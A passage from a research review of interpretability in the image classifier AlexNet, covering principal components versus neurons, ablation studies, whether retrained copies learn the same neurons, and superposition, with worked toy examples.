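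Under these assumptions, the first PC strongly influences which patches appear at each point. The neuron has much less influence, so the same patches may be among the closest to every point on its row. Even a neuron that detected cats perfectly could then produce a row with no visible order. This could help explain why the gap between PCs and neurons was so large in fc6 and fc7, where 4,096 neurons share the variance. It can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was also large in conv2, which has far fewer neurons.

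The study compares the highest-variance PCs with the highest-variance neurons. This is reasonable for someone who has time to examine only a few directions, but the highest-variance neurons may not be the most readable ones in the layer. A fairer comparison would match directions by variance. Volunteers could judge a lower-ranked PC, a neuron and a random direction that all have about the same variance, and also say what each row shows. If PCs still did best, their advantage would have to come from what they represent.

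*Network Dissection* offers a way to score PCs and neurons on the same scale, but only in convolutional layers and only for labelled concepts. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes another that needs neither labels nor volunteers. It scores a direction by the average similarity between pairs of images with the highest values along that direction. The method works for any direction, including neurons, PCs, and directions found by clustering or by sparse coding, which represents each activation vector as a sum of a few parts.

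One could easily compute this score for every neuron and PC in AlexNet, along with thousands of random directions. But it uses only top images, which is the main weakness of Szegedy and colleagues' comparison, and it would cover only one end of each PC unless the opposite direction is scored separately. Because the shuffling task and the similarity score have different weaknesses, doing well on both would be stronger evidence that a basis is readable than doing well on one.

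### Features that PCA misses

PCs must be perpendicular and maximise variance, which limits how interpretable they can be. An earlier paper from the same research group, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), shows how this can be a problem. It looked for tuning dimensions in InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. In neuroscience, a tuning dimension is a property of the input that accounts for much of the variance in a group of neurons, such as the angle of a curve. Other researchers had found groups of curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 in which each neuron responds most strongly to a different angle, so the group's combined activity tracks the angle of the curve.

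To see whether PCA could find such properties, the researchers first built an artificial layer whose properties they knew. It consisted of Gabor filters, which respond to stripes or edges and also appear in the early layers of trained networks. The filters differed in the spacing of their stripes (frequency), their angle, and whether dark came before light or light before dark (phase). The researchers ran ImageNet photographs through the filters and tried to recover these three properties from the activations alone.

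Principal component analysis (PCA) recovered frequency and phase but not angle, with either three or six components. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovered all three properties, and two other methods recovered none. The researchers suggest that PCA missed angle because its directions have to be perpendicular, while ICA's don't.

This restriction can hide a feature. Suppose, for example, that a layer represents two independent features of equal strength along the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which are about 37 degrees apart. The first PC is (0.95, 0.32), halfway between them, and holds 90% of the variance. The second is perpendicular to it and measures the difference between the features. Neither PC corresponds to a single feature, and neither does the first neuron, which responds to both.

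ICA uses more information than PCA. PCA uses only variances and correlations, whereas ICA looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Suppose cats and dogs appear equally often and independently of each other, and a layer has one neuron for each. Every direction holds 50% of the variance, so PCA can't distinguish between them. But "cat plus dog" and "cat minus dog" aren't independent, because if the sum is 2, both animals are present and the difference must be 0. ICA can therefore reject these mixtures and recover the two neurons.

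The researchers also tested both methods on the first two layers of InceptionV1. A previous study of individual neurons in these layers led them to expect seven tuning dimensions, including frequency, angle, phase and four colour contrasts. With 16 components, ICA found all seven in both layers. PCA found five in the first layer and six in the second. It missed the contrast between green and red in both layers, and frequency in the first. PCA did find angle in the real network, although it had missed it in the artificial filters.

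This evidence is limited because the researchers looked at generated images to decide whether a component matched an expected property, and they warn that people notice the changes they hope to find. They also took the list of expected properties from a study that examined neurons one at a time, so they judged PCA and ICA by a standard that came from neuron-based work. The results cover only early layers, where a few simple properties of edges and colours describe most neurons. The researchers note that the right tuning dimensions are much less clear in later layers.

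They also estimated that interpreting one direction by hand takes about two minutes. At that rate, 42 PCs would take about an hour and a half, and 2,782 neurons about 93 hours. This is a good reason to start with PCs for a quick overview of a layer, even if some of them mix several features.

The InceptionV1 and AlexNet studies are separate, although Dey and colleagues posted the AlexNet paper in 2025 as a new version of the InceptionV1 preprint. *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization* (Dey, 2021) presents them as two articles, the second of which uses a much improved visualisation method that made it possible to study every layer of AlexNet. The AlexNet study compares PCs with neurons, so it doesn't show whether ICA would also do better than PCA in that network.

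The researchers describe PCA as far from the ideal decomposition because it gives a linear view of activations that may lie on curved surfaces, and they suggest nonlinear methods such as sparse autoencoders as a next step. To see why curvature matters, suppose a layer represents an edge at angle θ by the activation vector (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), so that edges at all angles form a circle. If every angle is equally common, each of the two PCs accounts for half of the variance, and neither of them measures angle on its own. A value of 0 along (1, 0) could come from an edge at 45 degrees or one at 135 degrees.

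## What happens to recognition when single neurons are removed?

A neuron or a principal component can be easy to describe and still have no effect on what AlexNet recognises, so researchers also test neurons by removing them (ablation). Removing a single neuron hardly changes AlexNet's overall accuracy, but it can make the network much worse at recognising bedrooms or waterfalls.

### Zero or the mean

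Ablating a neuron means giving it the same value for every image, because later layers still need a number from it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of methods for studying the inside of networks, describes two common choices for that value, zero and the neuron's average over the training images.

Suppose a neuron's value *a* has mean *m* and variance σ² across images, and a neuron in the next layer gives it the weight *w*. Setting *a* to zero changes the next neuron's total by −*wa*, for an average squared change of *w*²(σ² + *m*²). Setting *a* to its mean changes the total by *w*(*m* − *a*), for an average squared change of only *w*²σ². If the neuron's value is always between 9 and 11, zeroing it lowers the value by about 10 on every image. That could harm recognition a lot even though the value carries little information about which image the network was given.

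In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) nonetheless found that fixing neurons at their means harmed recognition more than setting them to zero, as they removed more and more neurons from a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A possible reason is that many neurons are silent for most images. If a neuron is 10 for cats, which make up a tenth of the images, and 0 for everything else, its mean is 1. Setting it to 0 changes its response only to cat images, whereas setting it to 1 changes its response to every image and adds weak false evidence of a cat when there is none. With hundreds of neurons fixed at their means, this false evidence could add up.

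The AlexNet experiments below all use zero.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy on one class

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed random sets of neurons from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, one layer at a time. The intact network's five highest-scoring categories included the correct one for 79.1% of images. Removing 30% of conv1 reduced that accuracy by more than 70%. In conv2 to conv5, accuracy fell almost in proportion to the number of neurons removed. Removing neurons from fc6 and fc7 did less damage, which Cheney and colleagues expected because dropout had disabled random neurons in those layers during training.

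If the proportional fall in conv5 also applied to single neurons, removing one of its 256 would lower accuracy by about 79.1 / 256 = 0.3 percentage points. So we would expect a tiny change in overall accuracy even if every neuron in the layer mattered.

Overall accuracy can also hide severe damage to a few classes. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class. If removing a neuron lowers accuracy on one of 1,000 classes by 50 percentage points and does not affect the others, overall accuracy falls by 0.05 points.

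### Are selective neurons more important?

Morcos and colleagues asked whether a network depends most on the neurons that respond most selectively to one class. They tested a small fully connected network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but not AlexNet. They measured selectivity with the same calculation as CCMAS, applied to the class with the highest average response.

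Selective neurons were no more important than others. In the MNIST network, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and how much removing it increased the loss was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.43, so removing selective neurons tended to do less harm, although this negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying a network through its most selective neurons, or through images generated to excite them, may be misleading. They add that they measured selectivity only for classes, and that selectivity for simpler features might behave differently.

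Averaging over classes partly explains the ResNet-50 result, since a neuron that serves only one of 1,000 classes can't affect overall accuracy much. This objection is weaker for the other two results, because with ten classes, removing a neuron essential to one of them could lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points.

Morcos and colleagues also linked the effect of ablation to generalisation, meaning how well a network does on images it hasn't trained on. They shuffled some of the training labels, which forces a network to memorise images whose labels no longer follow any pattern. Networks trained this way lost accuracy faster as neurons were removed. The researchers suspected that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a disturbance is more likely to hit something the network uses. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on correct labels, the five that generalised best also withstood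 ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

This finding also holds for directions other than single neurons. Adding random noise to all neurons at once, which disturbs a layer along random directions, again disrupted the memorising networks more than those that generalise well. A network that generalises well seems to depend less on any one direction, whether or not that direction is a neuron.

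In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) removed each of the 4,096 neurons in fc6 of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, one at a time, and then did the same in fc7. The median removal raised the loss by 0.053% in fc6 and 0.064% in fc7. Removing more selective neurons tended to have less effect, though the correlation between selectivity and effect was much weaker in fc7 (−0.09) than in fc6 (−0.43).

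Removing some selective neurons from fc6 even lowered the loss slightly. Kanda and colleagues examined 597 of these neurons and found that removing one usually made the network worse on the neuron's own category and better on the others. Choosing neurons whose removal lowered the total loss almost guarantees the improvement on other categories, but it doesn't explain the harm to the neuron's own category. That harm suggests that these neurons help the network recognise their own categories, even though the total loss doesn't show it. The effects may be larger on ordinary photographs, because the researchers tested only the five images of each category that AlexNet recognised best, and it got 99.4% of those right with all its neurons intact.

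### Damage to particular classes

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately. AlexNet and ResNet-18, a newer image classifier, were trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a set of scene photographs. Most of the AlexNet results are for the network trained on Places365.

Neuron 115 in conv5 of that network responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing another neuron, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the conv5 neurons, removing that neuron alone lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class, but no single removal lowered overall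 accuracy by as much as 1%.

The ImageNet-trained AlexNet shows the same pattern. Removing a neuron that responds to signs on a white background mainly harmed recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, and removing a wheel neuron harmed recognition of classes in which wheels are important. *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models* (2023) reports that removing a neuron for mashed avocado dips cut accuracy on guacamole by 84%. The paper tested AlexNet and ResNet, both trained on ImageNet, and this neuron could be from either.

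These are the worst-affected classes for each neuron, so some of the drops will be inflated by luck. This is a bigger problem on ImageNet, which has only 50 validation images per class, so five extra mistakes cause a 10-point drop. On Places365, which has 200 images per class, the same drop takes 20 extra mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a neuron's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it affects overall accuracy. But removing a more selective neuron tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the class it affected most. The two studies therefore mostly agree on the facts, but differ on whether a neuron has to matter for all classes or only for some to count as important.

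A neuron's meaning also helps predict which class its removal will harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of the scene network from different random starts. They fitted a classifier on neurons from three copies to predict the most harmed class from a neuron's Network Dissection scores for all concepts. For neurons in the other two copies, the classifier was right 38.7% of the time, choosing among 365 classes. This is some of the best evidence that labels for AlexNet's neurons carry some information about what the neurons do, as well as what activates them.

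Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from conv5 by rotating the activations, setting one of the new values to zero and rotating back. Removing a single neuron harmed recognition of its worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. However, as in the earlier rotation tests, random directions are a weak baseline.

The damage from removing one neuron depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout of whole channels to conv5, the largest drops in class accuracy became much smaller, and Network Dissection found far fewer interpretable neurons in the layer. Overall accuracy was only 2% lower. Batch normalisation also reduced the drops in class accuracy. So the same architecture can learn to recognise scenes about as well while depending much less on single conv5 neurons.

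### Two neurons with the same signal

Dropout could have this effect by making a network more likely to store the same information in several neurons. Suppose two neurons each output 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and the next layer classifies an image as a cat if their sum is above 0.5. If either neuron is removed, the sum for a cat is still 1, so the classification doesn't change.

| Neurons removed | Sum for a cat | Cats recognised |
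|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100% |
| Either one | 1 | 100% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

If a layer has a local code for "cat" in which two neurons each detect cats perfectly, removing either one alone has no effect because the other remains. Someone who removed one neuron at a time might wrongly conclude that the layer spreads "cat" over many neurons.

A distributed code can produce the same null result. Suppose a layer has to distinguish cats, dogs, birds and fish using six neurons, one for each pair. The cat–dog neuron outputs 1 for cats and dogs, the cat–bird neuron for cats and birds, and so on. Each animal's score is the sum of the three neurons that respond to it. A cat photograph gives 3 for "cat" and 1 for each of the other animals, because each shares one neuron with cats. If we remove any one neuron, the right animal still scores at least 2 and no other scores more than 1, so the layer makes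 no mistakes.

If removing one neuron has no measurable effect on recognition, the rest of the network can perform the task without it. The neuron may still carry information, and the code could be either local or distributed.

Damage to a single class can also be misleading. If we remove all three neurons that respond to cats, a cat photograph scores 0 for every class. Dogs, birds and fish each lose one neuron but still score 2 for the right answer, so only cat recognition fails, even though each removed neuron responded just as strongly to another animal. In conv5 of the scene-trained AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues removed, one after another, the neurons whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five neurons and more than 40 after ten, whereas removing random neurons made almost no difference. This shows that a class depends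 heavily on a few neurons, but those neurons may also serve other classes.

Removing neurons in combination can account for redundancy. Conv5 has 32,640 pairs of neurons and fc6 has about 8.4 million, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes Neuron Shapley, which estimates a neuron's average contribution when different sets of other neurons are present. In the example with two cat neurons, whichever neuron we add first raises accuracy on cats from 0% to 100%, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each neuron is credited with 50 percentage points, compared with 0 when we remove it alone.

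Trained networks can have redundant neurons. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* tested networks whose neurons form a map. In some regions of the map, the neurons respond to much the same things, and in others their responses vary. In one version, removing a quarter of the neurons from the uniform regions lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 30.5%, while removing a quarter from the varied regions lowered it to 21.1%.

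### Removing groups of neurons

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, removed groups of neurons to test whether the neurons most useful to a probe are also the ones a network depends on. They studied AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet, using 50 classes for AlexNet and eight for the others.

For each neuron and class, they calculated the two averages that CCMAS uses, *m* for images of the class and *r* for other images. They measured the neuron's selectivity as *m* − *r* and its overall activity as *m* + *r*. They then divided each layer into four equal groups by selectivity and each of those into four equal groups by activity. In fc6, that makes 16 groups of 256 neurons.

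They trained a linear probe to recognise the class from each group alone. Then they set the whole group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in AlexNet's ranking of the 1,000 categories. If "junco" (a small bird) drops from first place to fourth, its rank deficit is 3.

Probes did best with groups of neurons that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other images. In ablation, by contrast, removing the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active caused the largest deficits, and in AlexNet few other groups had much effect. For bookcases, removing this group from conv3 lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places. For juncos, the most important group was in fc7, and no deficit exceeded 60 places.

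Removing the most selective and active group also did the most damage in the other three networks, though in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101 several other groups mattered too. Hayne and colleagues conclude that the neurons probes pick out are only weakly related to those whose removal harms recognition, and that selectivity and activity together predict the damage better than selectivity alone.

Morcos and colleagues may have found so little connection between selectivity and importance partly because their selectivity measure, CCMAS, is a ratio and doesn't reflect how active a neuron is overall. A neuron with mean activations of 0.2 for juncos and 0 for other images scores 1, while one with means of 20 and 10 scores only 0.33. Zeroing the second neuron removes 100 times as much activation on an average junco image, which would change the next layer's input more unless that layer's weights make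 up for the difference in scale.

Some of the mismatch between probes and ablation comes from how Hayne and colleagues measured damage. If a neuron outputs 0 for juncos and 5 for all other images, a probe can use it to recognise juncos perfectly. But zeroing the neuron has no effect on junco photographs, where it is already 0, and the rank deficit counts only photographs of the chosen class. The neuron might still be essential for stopping the network from mistaking other birds for juncos. Setting it to its mean, or counting how often other images are misclassified as juncos, could reveal this role.

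Groups of neurons with similar responses can also have clearly separate functions. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained an AlexNet to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same ImageNet photograph, without using the photographs' labels. They then picked out the neurons that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and added a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet categories on top of the network.

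Zeroing the face neurons in every layer lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten categories it harmed most. Zeroing the scene neurons raised accuracy on the same ten categories by 2.4 points. Zeroing random groups of the same size did not harm some categories much more than others. As in the work of Hayne and colleagues, accuracy fell more on categories that activated the removed group more strongly, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and the change in accuracy.

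However, the four groups were large, together containing about 36% of the neurons in fc6. The categories that suffered most when the face neurons were removed included several dog breeds, seat belts and cradles, so "face" describes only part of what those neurons contribute. Prince and colleagues compared their groups with random groups of neurons, but not with groups of other directions chosen for the same selectivity. Their results show that AlexNet's neurons fall into groups with different functions, but a rotated basis might contain such groups too.

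## Do separately trained networks learn the same neurons?

Removing neuron 115, a bed neuron in conv5 of one scene-trained AlexNet, makes the network worse at recognising bedrooms. Another copy trained from different starting weights may have a bed neuron with a different number, or it may spread the same information over several neurons.

Suppose training determines only that a layer represents two unrelated features of equal strength, wheels and fur. One run could produce a wheel neuron and a fur neuron. Another could produce two mixtures, 0.71 × (wheel + fur) and 0.71 × (wheel − fur), which span the same space. If each run produced a random mixture, its neurons would be an arbitrary result of its starting weights, and describing the space shared by all the runs would make more sense. If wheel and fur neurons appeared in every run, something in the data, the task or the architecture would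 have to favour those axes.

### Matching neurons one to one

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of AlexNet on ImageNet, starting from different random weights. The layers had the same widths as in the 2012 original, but each channel took input from every channel in the previous layer. The copies' top predictions were right for 58.65% to 58.84% of the validation images.

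They ran the validation images through two copies and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the same layer of the other. In convolutional layers, each image position counted as a separate observation. For conv1, the result is a 96 × 96 matrix. Correlation ignores scale, which helps because similar neurons can differ greatly in how strongly they activate. In conv2, a neuron that responds to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one copy, while similar neurons in two other copies averaged about 27.

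There are two ways to pair up neurons from such a matrix. Matching with repeats gives each neuron in the first copy its most correlated partner in the second, even if another neuron already has that partner. One-to-one matching uses every neuron exactly once and maximizes the sum of the paired neurons' correlations. Suppose the first copy has neurons A and B, the second has C and D, and the correlations are as follows.

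| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If repeats are allowed, A and B both pair with C, and the average correlation is 0.85. One-to-one matching pairs A with D and B with C, because 0.3 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. The average then drops to 0.55.

For most neurons in AlexNet, both methods gave the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the copies sometimes use different numbers of neurons for the same thing. If one copy has six neurons for faces and the other has five, the one-to-one method has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron.

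The share of neurons without a good match varied greatly between layers:

| Layer | Neurons | No match with a correlation above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

In conv1, the best-matched pairs of neurons had correlations near 1 and responded to nearly identical image patches, while the worst had correlations of about 0.3. In conv4, only about 30 of the 384 neurons had a match with a correlation above 0.5. This is a low threshold, since a neuron with a correlation of 0.5 predicts only 25% of its partner's variance. Li and colleagues don't report matches for fc6 or fc7.

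Correlation may have missed some matches. It compares two neurons at the same image position, so if both networks have a detector for thin vertical lines but one filter is centred a few pixels to the side, the correlation could be low. Correlation can also miss nonlinear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one neuron's value reduces uncertainty about another's, whatever the form of the relationship. Seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same, so nonlinear relationships probably don't explain most of the missing matches.

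### Predicting one neuron from several

A neuron without a single good partner might still be a simple combination of neurons in the other copy. To find such combinations, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one copy from a weighted sum of all the neurons in the same layer of the other. They chose the weights by minimising

squared prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights).

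The second term penalises every non-zero weight, so a larger λ leaves fewer neurons in the sum. If predictions stay accurate as λ grows large, a few neurons are enough to make them.

In conv1, the prediction error was 0.170 without a penalty and 0.172 with λ = 0.001. In conv2, the same penalty raised the error only from 0.372 to 0.392, and an average of 2.5 neurons predicted each neuron in the other copy. With a somewhat larger penalty in conv1, the average was 4.7 neurons, but the error rose to 0.235.

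Li and colleagues take neurons that have a good single match in the other network as evidence of a local code, and neurons that can be predicted from a few neurons there as evidence of a "slightly distributed" one. If the code were fully distributed, predicting each neuron would require most of the layer. They conclude that conv1 and conv2 use a mixture of local and slightly distributed codes.

The method gave no clear answer for conv3 to conv5, where errors were between 0.38 and 0.50 for every value of λ. Under the heaviest penalties, the errors in all five layers were close to 0.5, which is probably about the error from always predicting each neuron's average. The copies may have learned different things in conv3 to conv5, but the fitting may also have gone wrong. A small penalty reduced the error in every layer, even though a mapping without a penalty can use any weights that a penalised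 one can, so the mappings without a penalty had either overfitted or not finished training. Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand the poor results and draw no strong conclusions from them.

### Groups that recur

The researchers also looked for groups of neurons that correspond between copies. In conv1, they started from the prediction weights and repeatedly joined the neurons or groups with the largest weights between them. Most of the smallest groups contained one neuron from each copy. Some larger groups contained four from each, and the neurons from one copy helped predict several from the other.

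A second method clustered neurons in conv1 to conv5 by their correlations within and between copies. In conv2, it grouped four neurons from one copy with three from another, and all seven responded to green objects. Another group contained three neurons from each copy that responded to red and magenta objects. Some groups contained neurons from only one copy.

Li and colleagues conclude that the copies share small subspaces, but not the neurons that span them. This favours describing a layer by its subspaces, at least where no single neuron has a close match. The neurons in these groups could still be easy to interpret, and all seven of the green neurons might have a plain meaning.

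Edge detectors show how neurons can be readable without recurring. Suppose a neuron that prefers edges at angle φ responds to an edge at angle θ with cos 2(θ − φ), and all angles are equally common. One copy has neurons for 0 and 45 degrees, and the other has neurons for 22.5 and 67.5 degrees. The best match for the 22.5-degree neuron has a correlation of only cos 45° = 0.71, but a sum of two neurons predicts it perfectly:

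cos 2(θ − 22.5°) = 0.71 cos 2θ + 0.71 cos 2(θ − 45°).

One would call this a slightly distributed code by Li and colleagues' criterion, although each neuron simply detects edges at one angle.

### Comparing networks after a rotation

A correlation of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how well arbitrary directions would match. Suppose ten perpendicular directions share all of a layer's variance equally. A random direction would then have a correlation above 0.5 with a given neuron about 6% of the time, so at least one of 96 random directions would almost always exceed 0.5. Near-perfect matches like those in conv1 would still be very unlikely. Li and colleagues didn't measure this baseline, so some of the weaker matches could arise just because the networks share a space with few dimensions.

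Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a test that includes it. They first needed a score for layers of different sizes, because matching that allows repeats can make a large layer look similar to layers that are unrelated to each other. Suppose network X has three neurons, Y has three unrelated ones, and Z has copies of all six. With repeats allowed, every neuron in X and Y has a perfect match in Z, so X and Y each score 1 against Z but 0 against each other.

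Soft matching avoids this by giving each network a total weight of 1, divided equally among its neurons. With correlations *r*ᵢⱼ between neuron *i* of one network and neuron *j* of the other, the score is

*s* = max over *P* of Σᵢⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ*r*ᵢⱼ,

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the weight assigned to a pair, and each neuron has to use up exactly its own share. Each neuron in X has a share of 1/3, but its twin in Z can take only 1/6. The other 1/6 has to go to an unrelated neuron, so the score is 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. For layers of equal size, soft matching gives the average correlation after one-to-one matching.

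Khosla and Williams then rotated one network's activations in small steps towards a random basis, much as Bau and colleagues did when they counted labelled detectors, and recalculated the score at each step. The score fell steadily in both early and late convolutional layers. If training had left the axes arbitrary, rotating them further shouldn't have changed the score on average. The score also fell in all three kinds of comparison: between copies of ResNet20 that differed only in their starting weights, between ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs.

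These networks were not AlexNets. Khosla and Williams rotated the 64 conv1 filters of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and displayed the results. Many of the original filters were clear edge detectors, but the rotated filters showed almost no sign of them. This shows that the axes of one copy are unusual, but we need other evidence to show that they recur across copies. Li and colleagues provide it for conv1, where they found strong matches. The correlations for AlexNet's later layers still lack a rotated baseline.

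Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison to brains. They report that representational axes are consistent between people, between convolutional networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between networks and brain systems that process the same sense. Their conference abstract has no separate result for AlexNet.

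In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared neurons across 12 language models. The average correlation between matched neurons of different models was 0.27 in the original basis and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference that appeared in every comparison. Because random rotations are a weak baseline here too, they also searched for the rotation that would give the best match. That rotation matched the models far better than either the original basis or a random rotation, so these models share much more than can be seen by comparing individual axes.

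According to de Varda and colleagues, Khosla's group found that the original axes of convolutional networks came much closer to matching as well as the best rotation. This gives some support to using neurons as a basis for explaining image classifiers, but none of these studies reports the same comparison for AlexNet's middle layers. In conv4, 92% of neurons lack a good match. A rotation might improve the match a lot, or the copies might have learned different features that no rotation could align.

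### Why axes might recur

ReLU could explain any tendency of separately trained networks to learn the same neurons, since it acts on each neuron separately in every run. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a broader explanation, in which a task's constraints cause privileged axes to emerge.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether such axes help a network perform its task. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, including 100 with AlexNet's architecture. Each network was trained to classify images and also to make one of its layers either as similar as possible to the same layer of a reference network or as different from it as possible, as measured by soft matching. For every layer, the networks trained to be similar to the reference were more accurate than those trained to differ from it, and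 the gap was wider for deeper layers.

The researchers argue that this is evidence that particular axes have an advantage under constraints such as ReLU. But soft matching depends on what a layer represents as well as on its axes. Pushing a layer away from the reference could remove useful information, and pulling it closer could pass on some of what the reference had learned. Training other networks towards a rotated copy of the reference would help separate the effect of the axes from the effect of what the layer represents. The result is also for AlexNet's architecture on small photographs, not the ImageNet-trained network.

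ReLU can't be the only cause of special axes. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, studied AlexNet, two other convolutional networks and several vision transformers. For each network, they fitted a model that predicts one person's brain responses to photographs from the network's activations, then refitted it using only the neurons with the largest weights in that model. If a small set of neurons predicts the responses better than an equally small set of random directions, the useful information is concentrated in particular neurons.

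Robinson and Bonner found such concentration in only some networks, including transformers with no activation function at the output of the layers tested. In some transformers, the neurons did as well as principal components. Training mattered as well as architecture. Vision transformers trained without labels, or to match images with text, had more specialised neurons than those trained to classify ImageNet. Robinson and Bonner don't single out AlexNet in these results, and they compared networks with a brain rather than with retrained copies, so their study adds little evidence on whether AlexNet's neurons recur when the network is retrained.

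The language models also had recurring axes in layers where no activation function acts on each neuron separately. De Varda and colleagues suggest that one source could be Adam, a training method that scales each weight's update separately. Adam was introduced in 2014, after the original AlexNet, so ReLU is a more likely cause there.

In the language models, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew during training. Repeating this measurement on AlexNet would show how much of the similarity between copies comes from learning.

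### Recurring neurons and readable neurons

de Varda and colleagues distinguish between an axis that recurs and one that lines up with something people can interpret. The two can come apart. If school buses, bananas and goldfinches all help to make yellow a useful feature, every copy of AlexNet might learn a yellow neuron, which is easy to describe. But every copy might also learn the same neuron for wheels and faces, because the shared data and ReLU make that combination useful. Recurrence would then show that the mixture isn't an accident, without making it any easier to read. Li and colleagues raise this case themselves. They ask whether neurons that fire for both wheels and faces recur because they are helpful or are merely noisy features, and leave the question to future work. Scoring the matched and unmatched neurons with Network Dissection would test how far recurrence and readability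 go together.

Li and colleagues matched neurons but not principal components, so their results don't show whether components would recur more reliably. Components with much more variance than the rest probably would recur, if the networks represent similar things. But when two components have almost equal variances, a small difference between training runs can turn them into different mixtures of each other. A fair comparison would match neurons, principal components and random directions across the same set of AlexNets.

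## Do learned dictionaries of directions explain image classifiers better than neurons?

Most neurons in AlexNet's conv3 to conv5 have no close match in a retrained copy. One possible reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Each copy may then spread those features across its neurons differently. Dictionary learning is meant to recover such features by fitting a set of directions, called a dictionary, so that each activation vector is a sum of a few of them. Studies of other image classifiers have mostly found dictionary directions easier to interpret than neurons, although the comparisons tend to be set up in ways that favour the dictionary. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AlexNet.

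### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features: wheels, fur and text. It can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two. The table shows what each feature adds to the neurons' totals before ReLU.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fur | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Text | 0.26 | −0.97 |

Neuron 1 is positive for wheels and text, and neuron 2 is positive for wheels and fur, so neither represents a single feature. But the next layer can still recover all three features by taking a weighted sum of the two neurons along each feature's direction and applying ReLU. An image with only wheels gives 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71 = 1 for wheels. The sums for fur and text are both −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0.

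If an image has both wheels and fur, each scores only 0.5. If it has all three features, they cancel out, and the layer's activations are the same as for an image with none. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely appear together. If the features appear independently, only 0.7% of images contain more than one when each feature appears in 5% of images, compared with 50% when each appears in half.

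Principal component analysis can't recover these features, because its two components are perpendicular and at most one of them could match a feature. Independent component analysis wouldn't find all three either, because it too returns at most as many directions as there are neurons, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. A learned dictionary can have three directions even though the layer has only two neurons.

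Activations after ReLU leave less room for this arrangement, since two directions without negative weights can't be more than 90 degrees apart. If the three features lay along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), an image with the first two could produce the same activations as an image with the third. Larger layers have more room. In a layer of 256 neurons, two features that each use 16 neurons equally and share one of them have a cosine of 1/16, so they barely interfere.

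A layer can have mixed neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own perpendicular direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained toy networks with 20 neurons, varying the number of features and how often each was absent. When there were more features per neuron, superposition dominated even if the features were less rare. But in the first run, 82% of features appeared to be in superposition in a network with only 20 features, each absent 99% of the time. That network had enough neurons to represent every feature separately, and the cause turned out to be too little training.

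### Fitting a dictionary

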